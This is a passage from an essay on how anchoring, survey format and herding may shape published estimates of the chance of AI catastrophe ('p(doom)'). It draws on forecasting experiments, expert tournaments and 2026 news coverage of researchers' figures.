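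Even an implausible anchor can shift an estimate. People who considered whether Albert Einstein first visited the United States before or after 1215 shifted their estimates as much as people who considered 1905. This seems to conflict with the finding by Moussaïd and colleagues that another person's answer has less influence when it is very far from one's own. But their participants had already answered and could ignore the other person's answer, whereas people in anchoring experiments must compare the anchor with the true value before giving their own estimate. Scrolling past someone's 95% resembles the experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, while being asked by an interviewer "Is it higher or lower than 95%?" resembles an anchoring experiment.

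### Thinking about nuclear war

Most of these experiments used questions that people had hardly thought about and did not care about. The psychologist Scott Plous tested whether an anchor could move people's estimates of something they did care about, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He describes the experiments, first published in 1989, in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter.

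Between January 1985 and May 1987, Plous gave several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people. One group had to say whether the chance of nuclear war was greater or less than 1%. A second group did the same with 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their best estimate of the exact chance. A third group gave an estimate without considering any number first.

In every version, people who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the group with no anchor, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Asking for the chance that a war would *not* occur made no significant difference. The effect did not seem to depend on how much people knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were. The chapter reports the direction of the shifts but not their size, so it does not show whether the index was closer to the one for Everest or the one for the Toronto lakes.

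Plous's survey is probably the closest precedent for p(doom). Both questions concern an unprecedented catastrophe that people have strong feelings about, and neither group could check its answers. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without such a war, but that doesn't show whether 5% or 30% was the better estimate in 1986. The cases differ in that nobody in Plous's survey attributed the 90% to an expert, and everyone had to compare it with their own view. Many people who give a p(doom) have also seen several figures, high and low, over months or years, and Plous did not test how long the effect of a single anchor lasted.

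Plous also thought that advocates could anchor people by accident. He pointed to a 1986 newspaper column arguing that even a missile defence able to stop 99% of Soviet warheads might not be good enough. He said the column left readers with the idea that such defences are 99% effective, the opposite of what its author intended. An article arguing that a 50% p(doom) is absurd may likewise anchor its readers on 50%.

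### Do professionals resist?

Plous's chapter also describes a study Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale did with estate agents. Dozens of agents toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, and received ten pages of information about it and nearby properties. The packets differed only in the listing price. An appraiser had valued the house at $135,000.

| Listing price | Agents' mean estimate of its value | Agents' mean recommended selling price |
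|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

Estimates of the house's value differed by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, an index of 0.49. Most of that difference came from the lowest listing price, and the other three hardly changed the answers. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. This is weaker evidence of bias than the wheel of fortune result, because a listing price usually reflects what a seller or another agent thinks the house is worth, so it was reasonable for agents to take some account of it.

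In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on doctors' judgements, even when the doctors were accountable for them. But the doctors who saw high anchors chose the same treatments as those who saw low ones. A researcher's p(doom) might similarly rise from 5% to 15% after a conversation without any change in the policies she supports or the work she does. Policymakers who use her number directly would still be relying on the higher estimate.

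Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and the cause matters for undoing it. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start at the anchor and adjust too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor. Chapman and Johnson describe two other possible causes. The anchor may change which facts come to mind or how people translate a settled opinion into a number.

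If an anchor works through memory, someone who has just read "90%" may recall more of the arguments for catastrophe and then give them as their reasons. Telling them afterwards to ignore the number would come too late. That would fit the finding that warnings did not reduce anchoring in the experiments Chapman and Johnson reviewed. Most participants who showed the effect also denied that the number had influenced them.

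### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The form of a question can shift an estimate far more than a number spun on a wheel of fortune. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). The institute's research director discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, participants from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

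| Median estimate | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as 1 in X | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 6% | 3% |

The estimate for extinction fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. People online usually call this six orders of magnitude, which slightly overstates it. When answering in percentages, the typical respondent thought AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as a fair coin is to land on heads five or six times in a row. The typical answer in odds made it less likely than a particular baby becoming president.

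Critics of p(doom) surveys argue that asking for percentages inflates the answers. They say that everyday percentages mostly run from 1 to 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible writes 1% or 2%, which look like very low percentages. One critic observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one, though they are equal. If these critics are right, the public never really believed in a 2% risk, and the experts' 3% may also be partly an artefact of the format.

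The odds format may instead have pushed estimates down. People mostly hear odds in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, and the survey had just shown them several tiny probabilities. After reading the examples about lightning and presidents, they may have assumed that one in several million was a normal answer.

The survey changed the format and introduced the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate their effects. One participant in the online debate proposed testing them separately. Some people would see the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others would see odds beside more ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. If the answers stayed as low as one in millions only when the rare events were present, the examples would be responsible. The test would show what moved the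 answers, but not which answer was closest to the truth.

The comparison between risks, however, changed little with the format. The median for AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable opinion of AI's share of the danger, but hardly any opinion of how large the danger is. We may therefore learn more by asking people to rank risks than by asking them for probabilities.

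It's less clear how much this applies to the experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the format probably affected both groups in the tournament less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the questions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed, and expected superforecasters to be the least affected, but replied that the effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would end up near 1 in 300,000, and the eightfold disagreement between them about AI would almost disappear.

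In other experiments, anchors shifted the estimates of doctors and estate agents, so expertise is no guarantee against anchoring. But the agents' estimates moved by only about a tenth, far less than a factor of 600,000. Estate agents learn what houses sell for, which limits how far an anchor can move them. Experts on AI risk have no record of past extinctions to limit them in the same way, but many have used the percentage format for years, and that alone may keep their answers stable. One critic noted that people who have publicly given a percentage may be anchored to their own figure and find it hard to change.

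### A list of answers as a set of anchors

Survey designers can also introduce anchors through the answers they offer. One survey asked AI researchers to choose, from a list of probabilities, the one closest to their estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The list began at 0.0001% and had five options below 1%. It then rose in steps of one percentage point to 10% and in steps of five points to 100%.

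A researcher who had asked a similar question without a list of options objected that this list had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. In his view, so many fine distinctions among low probabilities made low answers seem normal. The middle one of the 33 options was 20%, so a respondent who picked the middle option to seem moderate would have given an answer far below 50%. The researcher also noticed that he had to scroll down three pages to see options as high as 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

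Chapman and Johnson describe one reason lists might have this effect. In conversation, people assume that others mention things because they are relevant, and respondents may assume the same about the numbers in a survey. That is reasonable, but they would then be learning what the survey's writer considers relevant, and the writer may know no more about the risk than they do.

Some of the fine distinctions seem justified, because going from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the risk by ten, and a list in steps of five points could not record that change. But the same argument applies at the top, where going from 99% to 99.9% divides the chance of survival by ten. The list had no option between 95% and 100%, so someone who believed 98% had to overstate or understate their view.

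The list also left out very low estimates. Its lowest option was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. When members of the public were asked for odds, their median answer was 1 in 30 million, thirty times smaller, so the typical respondent to that survey could not have found their answer on this list. Any list excludes some answers and makes others look ordinary. An open question avoids this, but if it asks for a percentage, it keeps whatever pull the percentage format has.

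The objection is plausible but does not show that the list lowered the estimates. To test that, someone would have to give comparable groups of researchers different lists, or give one group a list and another an open question, and compare the answers.

### When moving towards a number is reasonable

The wheel-of-fortune experiment shows a bias because the wheel's numbers had nothing to do with Africa. Chapman and Johnson restrict their definition of anchoring to uninformative anchors for this reason. Someone who agrees that a number is irrelevant but moves their estimate towards it anyway can't defend the change as learning. A p(doom) from someone who has studied AI for twenty years is different, because it is evidence about arguments the reader may not know.

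How far a reader should move follows from the result by Tian and colleagues that unbiased, independent estimates should count in proportion to their accuracy. With two estimates, the best weight to put on the published figure is

weight = own error variance / (own error variance + published figure's error variance)

Suppose a reader's own estimate is 4% and an expert publishes 10%. If their typical errors are equal, the expert's estimate gets a weight of 0.5 and the reader should move to 7%. If the expert's typical error is twice the reader's, the weight falls to 0.2 and the reader should move to 5.2%. If the 10% were an arbitrary number that pulled the reader 36% of the way, the reader would move to 6.2%, between the other two results. Someone who saw only the reader's first and second estimates could not tell sensible updating from anchoring.

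The size of the movement also doesn't show whether people are treating the number as evidence. In experiments by Gradassi and colleagues, people moved 30% to 37% of the way towards a stranger's estimate, about the same as the index of 0.36 for a number from a wheel. The two measures are not quite the same, because Gradassi's participants had already given an answer and the people who watched the wheel had not.

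Moving towards other people's numbers can also make estimates more accurate, even when somebody has deliberately selected those numbers. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, asked 216 students to estimate 36 large quantities, then showed them some of their group's answers and let them revise. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and the researchers knew from earlier data roughly by how much. If a group's median was 5,000, the true figure was likely to be nearer 13,000. Accuracy improved most when the researchers showed students the answers closest to this corrected figure rather than to the median. The method depended on knowing which way people usually miss, and nobody knows that for p(doom).

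Whether the movement depends on things that should matter is a better test of learning than how large it is. A reader who is learning should move further towards a careful survey than towards a dice roll, and should reach the same estimate whichever of two equally good figures they see first. Someone who ends at 8% after reading 10% and then 2%, but at 4% after reading them in the other order, is giving too much weight to the figure they read first.

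Suppose researchers ask three similar groups for a p(doom). The first group sees no number beforehand and gives a median of 4%. The second sees 10%, knowing that a computer picked it at random, and gives 5.5%. The third sees 10% as the median of an expert survey and gives 7%. A random number alone would then have produced half of the third group's three-point shift. The other half would be a response to the experts, and whether it is too large or too small depends on how accurate they are.

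It also depends on where the experts got their figure. If most of them answered 10% because they had seen 10% somewhere else, the reader who moves to 7% has reasoned correctly, but from a figure that is less informative than it seems. The reader would be treating the effect of the experts' own anchoring as evidence.

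## What happens when forecasters see each other's probabilities?

Researchers can check forecasts of company profits or elections within months, and so learn whether forecasters who saw each other's numbers did better than those who didn't. These forecasts resemble p(doom) more than questions about calories or murders do, because nobody can know the answer when the forecast is made.

### Hiding the average from earnings forecasters

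Estimize, a website founded in 2011, lets anyone forecast a company's reported quarterly profit per share. Users forecast one after another, and until late 2015 each could first open a page showing all the forecasts so far and their average, which the site calls the consensus. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used the site's records of which pages people opened. The data covered 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. About a third of the forecasters worked in finance, and a fifth were students.

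People who had looked at the page showing others' forecasts were about 0.7 cents per share more accurate than those who forecast the same announcement without looking. But Da and Huang estimate that the consensus would miss by 3.8 cents more if everyone had looked than if nobody had, and the median miss was only three cents.

They also split the forecasts for each announcement into two groups and compared them:

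| Share of announcements in which the group did better | People who looked | People who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of individuals | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Diversity of forecasts | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy of the group's average | 40.8% | 59.2% |

Looking at the page reduced both individual error and the diversity of forecasts, but it usually reduced diversity more, so by the diversity prediction theorem the average forecast usually became less accurate.

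Da and Huang also measured how much weight people gave to their own information. Suppose the consensus is 100 cents and a forecaster's own research points to 110. If the two are equally reliable, her best forecast is 105. If she says 108 instead, she has given her research a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.5, and on average she will be 3 cents too high for a departure of 8 cents from the consensus. The ratio of error to departure, here 0.375, shows how far people overweight their own information. It was 0.42 among people who hadn't looked at others' forecasts, which means they gave their own information about 1.7 times the best weight. Among people who had looked, it was 0.15, or about 1.2 times the best weight.

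The weight that a forecaster should give her own evidence to minimize her own error is far too low for the consensus. Suppose four people have forecast independently and a fifth has equally good evidence of her own. Her most accurate forecast gives four fifths of the weight to the others' average and one fifth to her own evidence. But when the site averages her forecast with the other four, her evidence makes up only 4% of the new consensus. If she had ignored the others and reported only what her own evidence suggested, it would have made up its fair share of 20%. Her forecast would have been much worse, but the consensus would have been better. Da and Huang conclude that overconfident forecasters, who stick too closely to their own information, make the crowd more accurate.

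### The blind experiment

People may look at the page because they have little information of their own, which would make the comparison misleading. In 2015 Da and Huang therefore ran experiments with Estimize. Randomly chosen users saw a blind version of the page for randomly chosen companies, which hid the consensus and all individual forecasts. Once they had forecast, the site showed them the full page and let them revise. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who saw the full page, which gave them 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

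People who saw the full page were again slightly more accurate individually, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts varied about 11% less. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang put the probability of such a result arising by chance at less than 1 in 10,000, which looks too small. If each average were equally likely to be closer, as in a coin toss, the blind average would be closer at least 62 times out of 103 about 2% of the time. The result is decent evidence that blind forecasting helped, but much weaker evidence than Da and Huang suggest.

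For the 13 companies in the pilot, Da and Huang compared the same people's forecasts before and after they saw the full page. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies and the revised average for two, with one tie. Most of the margins were tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple, but for the drug company Gilead the revised average was 2.9 cents closer to the truth. The blind average's ten wins totaled 3.2 cents, as did the revised average's two, so the blind average was closer more often but the average error was the same before and after the exchange.

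Estimize found the results persuasive enough to hide other people's forecasts from every user from November 2015. Over the next year, its consensus beat the average of Wall Street analysts 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiments. The gain was largest for companies with ten forecasts or fewer (from 55% to 64%). For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the rise from 62% to 67% could be due to chance. Nobody randomised the switch, so other changes that year may have contributed to the gains.

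Estimize hid the crowd's forecasts from blind users, but they could still see the Wall Street average, so their forecasts weren't fully independent. Similarly, a p(doom) survey that hides respondents' answers from each other doesn't remove the influence of estimates they have already read in the news.

Da and Huang also asked whose forecasts people followed. They ranked users by how often others viewed them, using Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The most viewed users were no more accurate than the rest, but people gave less weight to their own information when the page included those users' forecasts. The final consensus also moved in the direction those users had taken. When a company's share price had fallen but the most viewed users were optimistic, the final consensus was less accurate because later forecasters passed on the mistake instead of correcting it.

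### Share prices and four neighbours

Joshua Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, includes the experiment with networks of forty people and another on share prices. For the second, he recruited 1,286 people online with at least a year's investing experience to forecast the prices of 55 shares and funds about four weeks ahead. For each share or fund, 40 people formed a network with four contacts each, and another 40 worked alone. Everybody forecast three times, with a minute for each answer. Between answers, people in the networks saw the average forecast of their four contacts. Everyone also saw a price chart and recent headlines, and earned more money for a more accurate final forecast.

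Errors here are roughly percentages of the price:

| | First forecast | Third forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Individual error, networks | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Individual error, working alone | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Error of the group's average, networks | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Individual error in the networks fell by a quarter, which was statistically significant, unlike the small changes in the other two rows. The spread of forecasts in the networks fell by more than half. People had moved towards an average that was already more accurate than most of their individual forecasts, and the average had stayed where it was.

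Becker found that the least accurate quarter of forecasters gained most. When they revised their estimates, they improved 86% of the time in the networks and 74% of the time alone. The most accurate quarter did no worse in the networks than alone, so these gains did not come at their expense. After the first exchange, people who moved towards their contacts' average became more accurate, while people who moved away from it became less accurate.

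All 55 forecasts covered roughly the same few weeks from late November 2017, so a general rise in the market would have affected many of them at once, and they are not fully independent tests. The forecasters also had a very good starting point in the current price, which Becker suggests left the average little room to improve. People estimating p(doom) have no comparable starting point.

Becker's participants and the blind users on Estimize wrote down a forecast before they saw anyone else's, and the exchange did not change the typical error of the average forecast much in either case. The consensus seems to have lost more accuracy where people saw others' forecasts before making their own.

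### Working alone, seeing the crowd, joining a team

In 2011 the research arm of the US intelligence agencies started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues led one of these groups, the Good Judgment Project, and ran experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, in which people forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

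The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and others to join teams of up to 25. Team members shared news, explained their reasoning and criticised each other on a website. They could tell each other their forecasts, but the site did not display them systematically.

Mellers and colleagues scored each person with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the average scores of people who had received no training in probability, for forecasts at different points in a question's life:

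| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, seeing the crowd | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1: in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2: alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Seeing the crowd's probabilities helped a little, and it helped more among people who had received 45 minutes of probability training. Teams did better still. In the first year, their advantage over people who saw only the probabilities grew from zero in the first week to 0.08 in the last. This suggests teams gained mainly by passing on news as it arrived, since any gain from comparing opinions should have appeared at the start. Team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

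In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five separate teams and called them superforecasters. Their last-week score was 0.07. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, so much of their lead may have come from keeping their forecasts up to date.

Mellers and colleagues write that their results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". That is right for the accuracy of individuals, which these scores measure, but people who argue for independence usually care about the accuracy of the average. Da and Huang found that the consensus got worse even as individuals improved, and the Good Judgment scores are compatible with that. The Good Judgment researchers combined forecasters' answers with statistical methods, which they report elsewhere. Teams also received extra lessons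 in giving reasons and criticising each other's arguments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking.

A team can also be confidently wrong. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

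Researchers later disputed whether teams helped at all. Forecasters in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, fitted a model that separates a person's forecasting ability from those choices. After they accounted for the choices, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing good questions and good moments is part of what accurate forecasters do. She proposes a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

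The critics' version of the comparison is more useful for p(doom), because everyone in a survey gets the same question and nobody can improve their forecast by waiting until the week before the deadline. A group discussing extinction by 2100 can't expect any gains that tournament teams got from good timing and fresh news.

The quality of the discussion probably matters too. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analyzes what forecasting teams wrote to each other and finds that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities. Good teams may find it easier to cooperate, so this doesn't show that cooperation made them accurate.

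### Four months of argument about extinction

Forecasting tournaments work because questions resolve and forecasters learn how accurate they were. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledges that this makes them a poor fit for existential risk, where feedback is slow and short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute still ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

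Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes a four-stage deliberative process. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could read each other's forecasts and reasons and revise their own. Next, the organisers combined superforecaster and expert teams so that each group saw the other's arguments. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning and made its last forecasts.

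The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that helped other people. Because nobody could score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay anyone, it rewarded some answers for how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and let the two groups converge on good estimates, but in most categories of risk they didn't. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The two groups' final medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%, almost eight times apart.

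The two sides must have moved very little towards each other. In the experiments by Gradassi and colleagues, people moved about 30% of the way towards a stranger's estimate. If each side had done the same, with distance measured in ratios because the probabilities are so small, two groups that started a factor of eight apart would have ended up a little more than a factor of two apart. To finish almost a factor of eight apart, they would have had to start about a factor of 175 apart, which nobody has suggested.

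Like the spread of the survey answers, the gap between the two medians sets a minimum error. If the right probability were about 1.1%, midway between the medians in ratio terms, each median would be wrong by a factor of 2.8. If it were any other value, at least one median would be further off.

### Why didn't they meet in the middle?

If the two sides were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each should have given the other's estimate as much weight as its own, and both should have ended with the same estimate.

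Later evidence makes it harder for superforecasters or experts to justify keeping their original estimates by pointing to a better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. Neither could have known this in 2022, though, and skill at forecasting a benchmark score three years ahead may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

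In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the result puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory says they should. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon face the embarrassment of being wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

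That last finding matters for herding because people can only move towards the estimates they think others hold. A researcher who believes that most of her colleagues say 15%, when they say 5%, may raise her own estimate to fit in with a consensus that doesn't exist. The finding could also explain some of the lack of movement, since someone who wrongly believes others already agree with him has less reason to reconsider.

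A more charitable explanation is that the two sides disagreed about something that four months of argument couldn't resolve, such as how much to trust long chains of reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet. A superforecaster who has seen many dramatic predictions fail might accept each step of an expert's argument but still discount the conclusion, and hearing the same argument from another expert would give her no reason to change her mind.

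### Sceptics and worriers look for a test

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project on AI alone, which it published in March 2024. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk and asked them to find out why. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about how likely an existential catastrophe is by 2100, a broader outcome than extinction.

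At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of such a catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of twenty. Both sides therefore expected to keep disagreeing for most of the decade, even though they had agreed on what to watch for.

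The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. A large part of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong and what counts as a catastrophe. Two people can hold nearly the same view of where AI is heading and publish p(doom) figures more than a hundred times apart, because one thinks a catastrophe could happen before 2100 and the other doubts it.

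The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their responses can't show how a typical group of researchers would respond to each other. People with unusually high or low estimates also tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, even if they have talked to nobody. A small movement towards the middle would therefore have been weak evidence of persuasion, and it is more striking that the estimates barely moved.

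### What a lack of movement leaves open

The evidence from both projects partly supports the view that people who have thought hard about AI risk resist influence, and that worries about herding are exaggerated. The two sides did not converge after months of reading other people's numbers and reasons, so a single newspaper article is unlikely to move such people very far. Students who have a minute to think about a quantity that is new to them are a poor guide to how people who have thought hard about the subject behave.

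But the medians of two groups can stay the same while people herd within each group. Suppose four superforecasters start at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.5%, and four experts at 1%, 2%, 4% and 12%. Each group first talks among itself, and everyone moves halfway to their own group's median.

| | Before | After | Median before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.4 |
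| Experts | 1, 2, 4, 12 | 2, 2.5, 3.5, 7.5 | 3 |

The range on each side has halved, while the medians are as far apart as before. If the two sides then meet and nobody changes their estimate, an observer who compares the medians will conclude that there was no convergence. The tournament had people of the same kind talk first, which could have had this effect. Someone who has just heard a dozen colleagues confirm a low estimate may also be harder to persuade when the other side arrives. Testing this would require comparing the spread within each group at every stage, using only the people who took part in all of them, because those who drop out may hold different views from those who stay.

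Other people's estimates may also have influenced the experts before the tournament began. By June 2022 Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10 in his book *The Precipice*, and a survey of AI researchers had given a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. An expert on AI risk would very likely have known both figures. Suppose the experts would have said 1% if they had never seen anyone else's estimate, but years of reading had raised that to 3%. If they entered the tournament at 3% and still said 3% after four months of argument, its results would not show that published figures had tripled their estimate.

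Having participants forecast alone at first does not remove this problem. Their first answers were independent of other participants' answers in the tournament but not of what they had read earlier, just as the blind users on Estimize had still seen Wall Street's average. An experiment can measure only the influence that occurs while it is running.

Earlier exposure could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates. People who work on AI risk read each other's estimates, while superforecasters spend more of their time on elections and wars and may have seen fewer AI risk estimates. But people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to take jobs studying it, which would produce the same gap even if reading others' estimates had no effect.

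The gap rules out the possibility that everyone simply copied the best-known figures, since the superforecasters would then not have ended at 0.38%. At least two bodies of opinion about AI extinction have stayed separate despite considerable pressure to converge. That is reassuring, but if the members of each side share most of their errors, the 169 forecasters may be closer to two independent estimates than to 169.

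Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of experts and superforecasters who answer new surveys at regular intervals. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets the institute track individuals, which separate surveys can't do. But the institute publishes the results, so members can read the median from an earlier round before they answer again. They also see the same new AI models appear between rounds. If their answers converge over several years, the cause could be either the published median or a common reaction to events. To separate the two, the organisers could show the earlier results to a random half of the panel just before a new round and give the other half no reminder. The difference between the halves would estimate the effect of seeing the results, but would understate it if some members had already read them.

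## Have widely published p(doom) figures shaped the estimates given later?

Anyone can look up other people's p(doom) figures in a minute before giving their own. One list that volunteers maintain online gave figures for 39 people in late November 2026, including AI researchers, heads of companies, journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The lowest figure was 0%, from the investor Marc Andreessen, and the highest was 99.999999%, the upper end of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's range.

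The estimates vary too widely for everyone to be copying one number, but 10% comes up often. Eleven of the 39 entries give it as the estimate or as one end of a range, including those for Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the philosopher Toby Ord. People might produce this pattern because they had read each other's estimates, or because they independently favour round numbers.

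To separate the two, we would need to know what each person had seen before answering, and the list doesn't even reliably show who spoke first. It dates the 5–50% range from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but that is when someone looked it up. Legg gave the range in an online interview in May 2011. A researcher who sorted the list by date would wrongly conclude that Legg could have been influenced by a figure Geoffrey Hinton gave in June 2024.

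Short entries in lists of p(doom) figures also omit the conditions attached to an estimate, or give them only in a footnote. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is listed at 50%, which is his estimate of the probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put extinction at about 20%. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90% because he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of one AI takeover scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was describing how sure people should be, so a reader who takes the middle of the range as his estimate would wrongly attribute 50% to him.

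Other collections keep more detail. A member of the effective altruism community compiled a database of existential risk estimates with their definitions and caveats, and warns that most of the estimates aren't directly comparable.

### Ten per cent in September 2026

Early in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, without giving a probability, that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger supported the warning, repeating the words "earnestly believe", and added his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports both statements, but its summary attributes the 10% to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which many readers would take to mean by 2030 instead of 2036.

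That same week, Hinton told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The number and the deadline match Hubinger's, and Hinton sounds as if he is agreeing with a figure someone else had already mentioned. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* instead reports that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Readers of both men's figures could easily count two independent estimates, when Hinton may only have been calling an existing one plausible.

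NDTV also mentions a third 10%, which it describes as the chance more than 270 experts gave of AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. In the underlying study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks separately and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale if the world carried on as usual. An AI-caused financial crash that killed nobody would count if the losses were large enough. This 10% and Hubinger's are estimates of very different things, but someone who remembers only the number may feel that one confirms the other.

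Apart from Hinton, the people quoted that autumn did not refer to anyone else's number. Irving compared the risk to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Christiano gave no probability but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Their silence about other people's figures is weak evidence that they were not influenced, since most participants in anchoring experiments deny that the number they were shown affected them.

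Coxon also said that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If he is right, published figures may be lower than what the people who gave them believe, and anyone who adjusts their own estimate towards those figures is adjusting towards an understated number.

### Hinton's two figures

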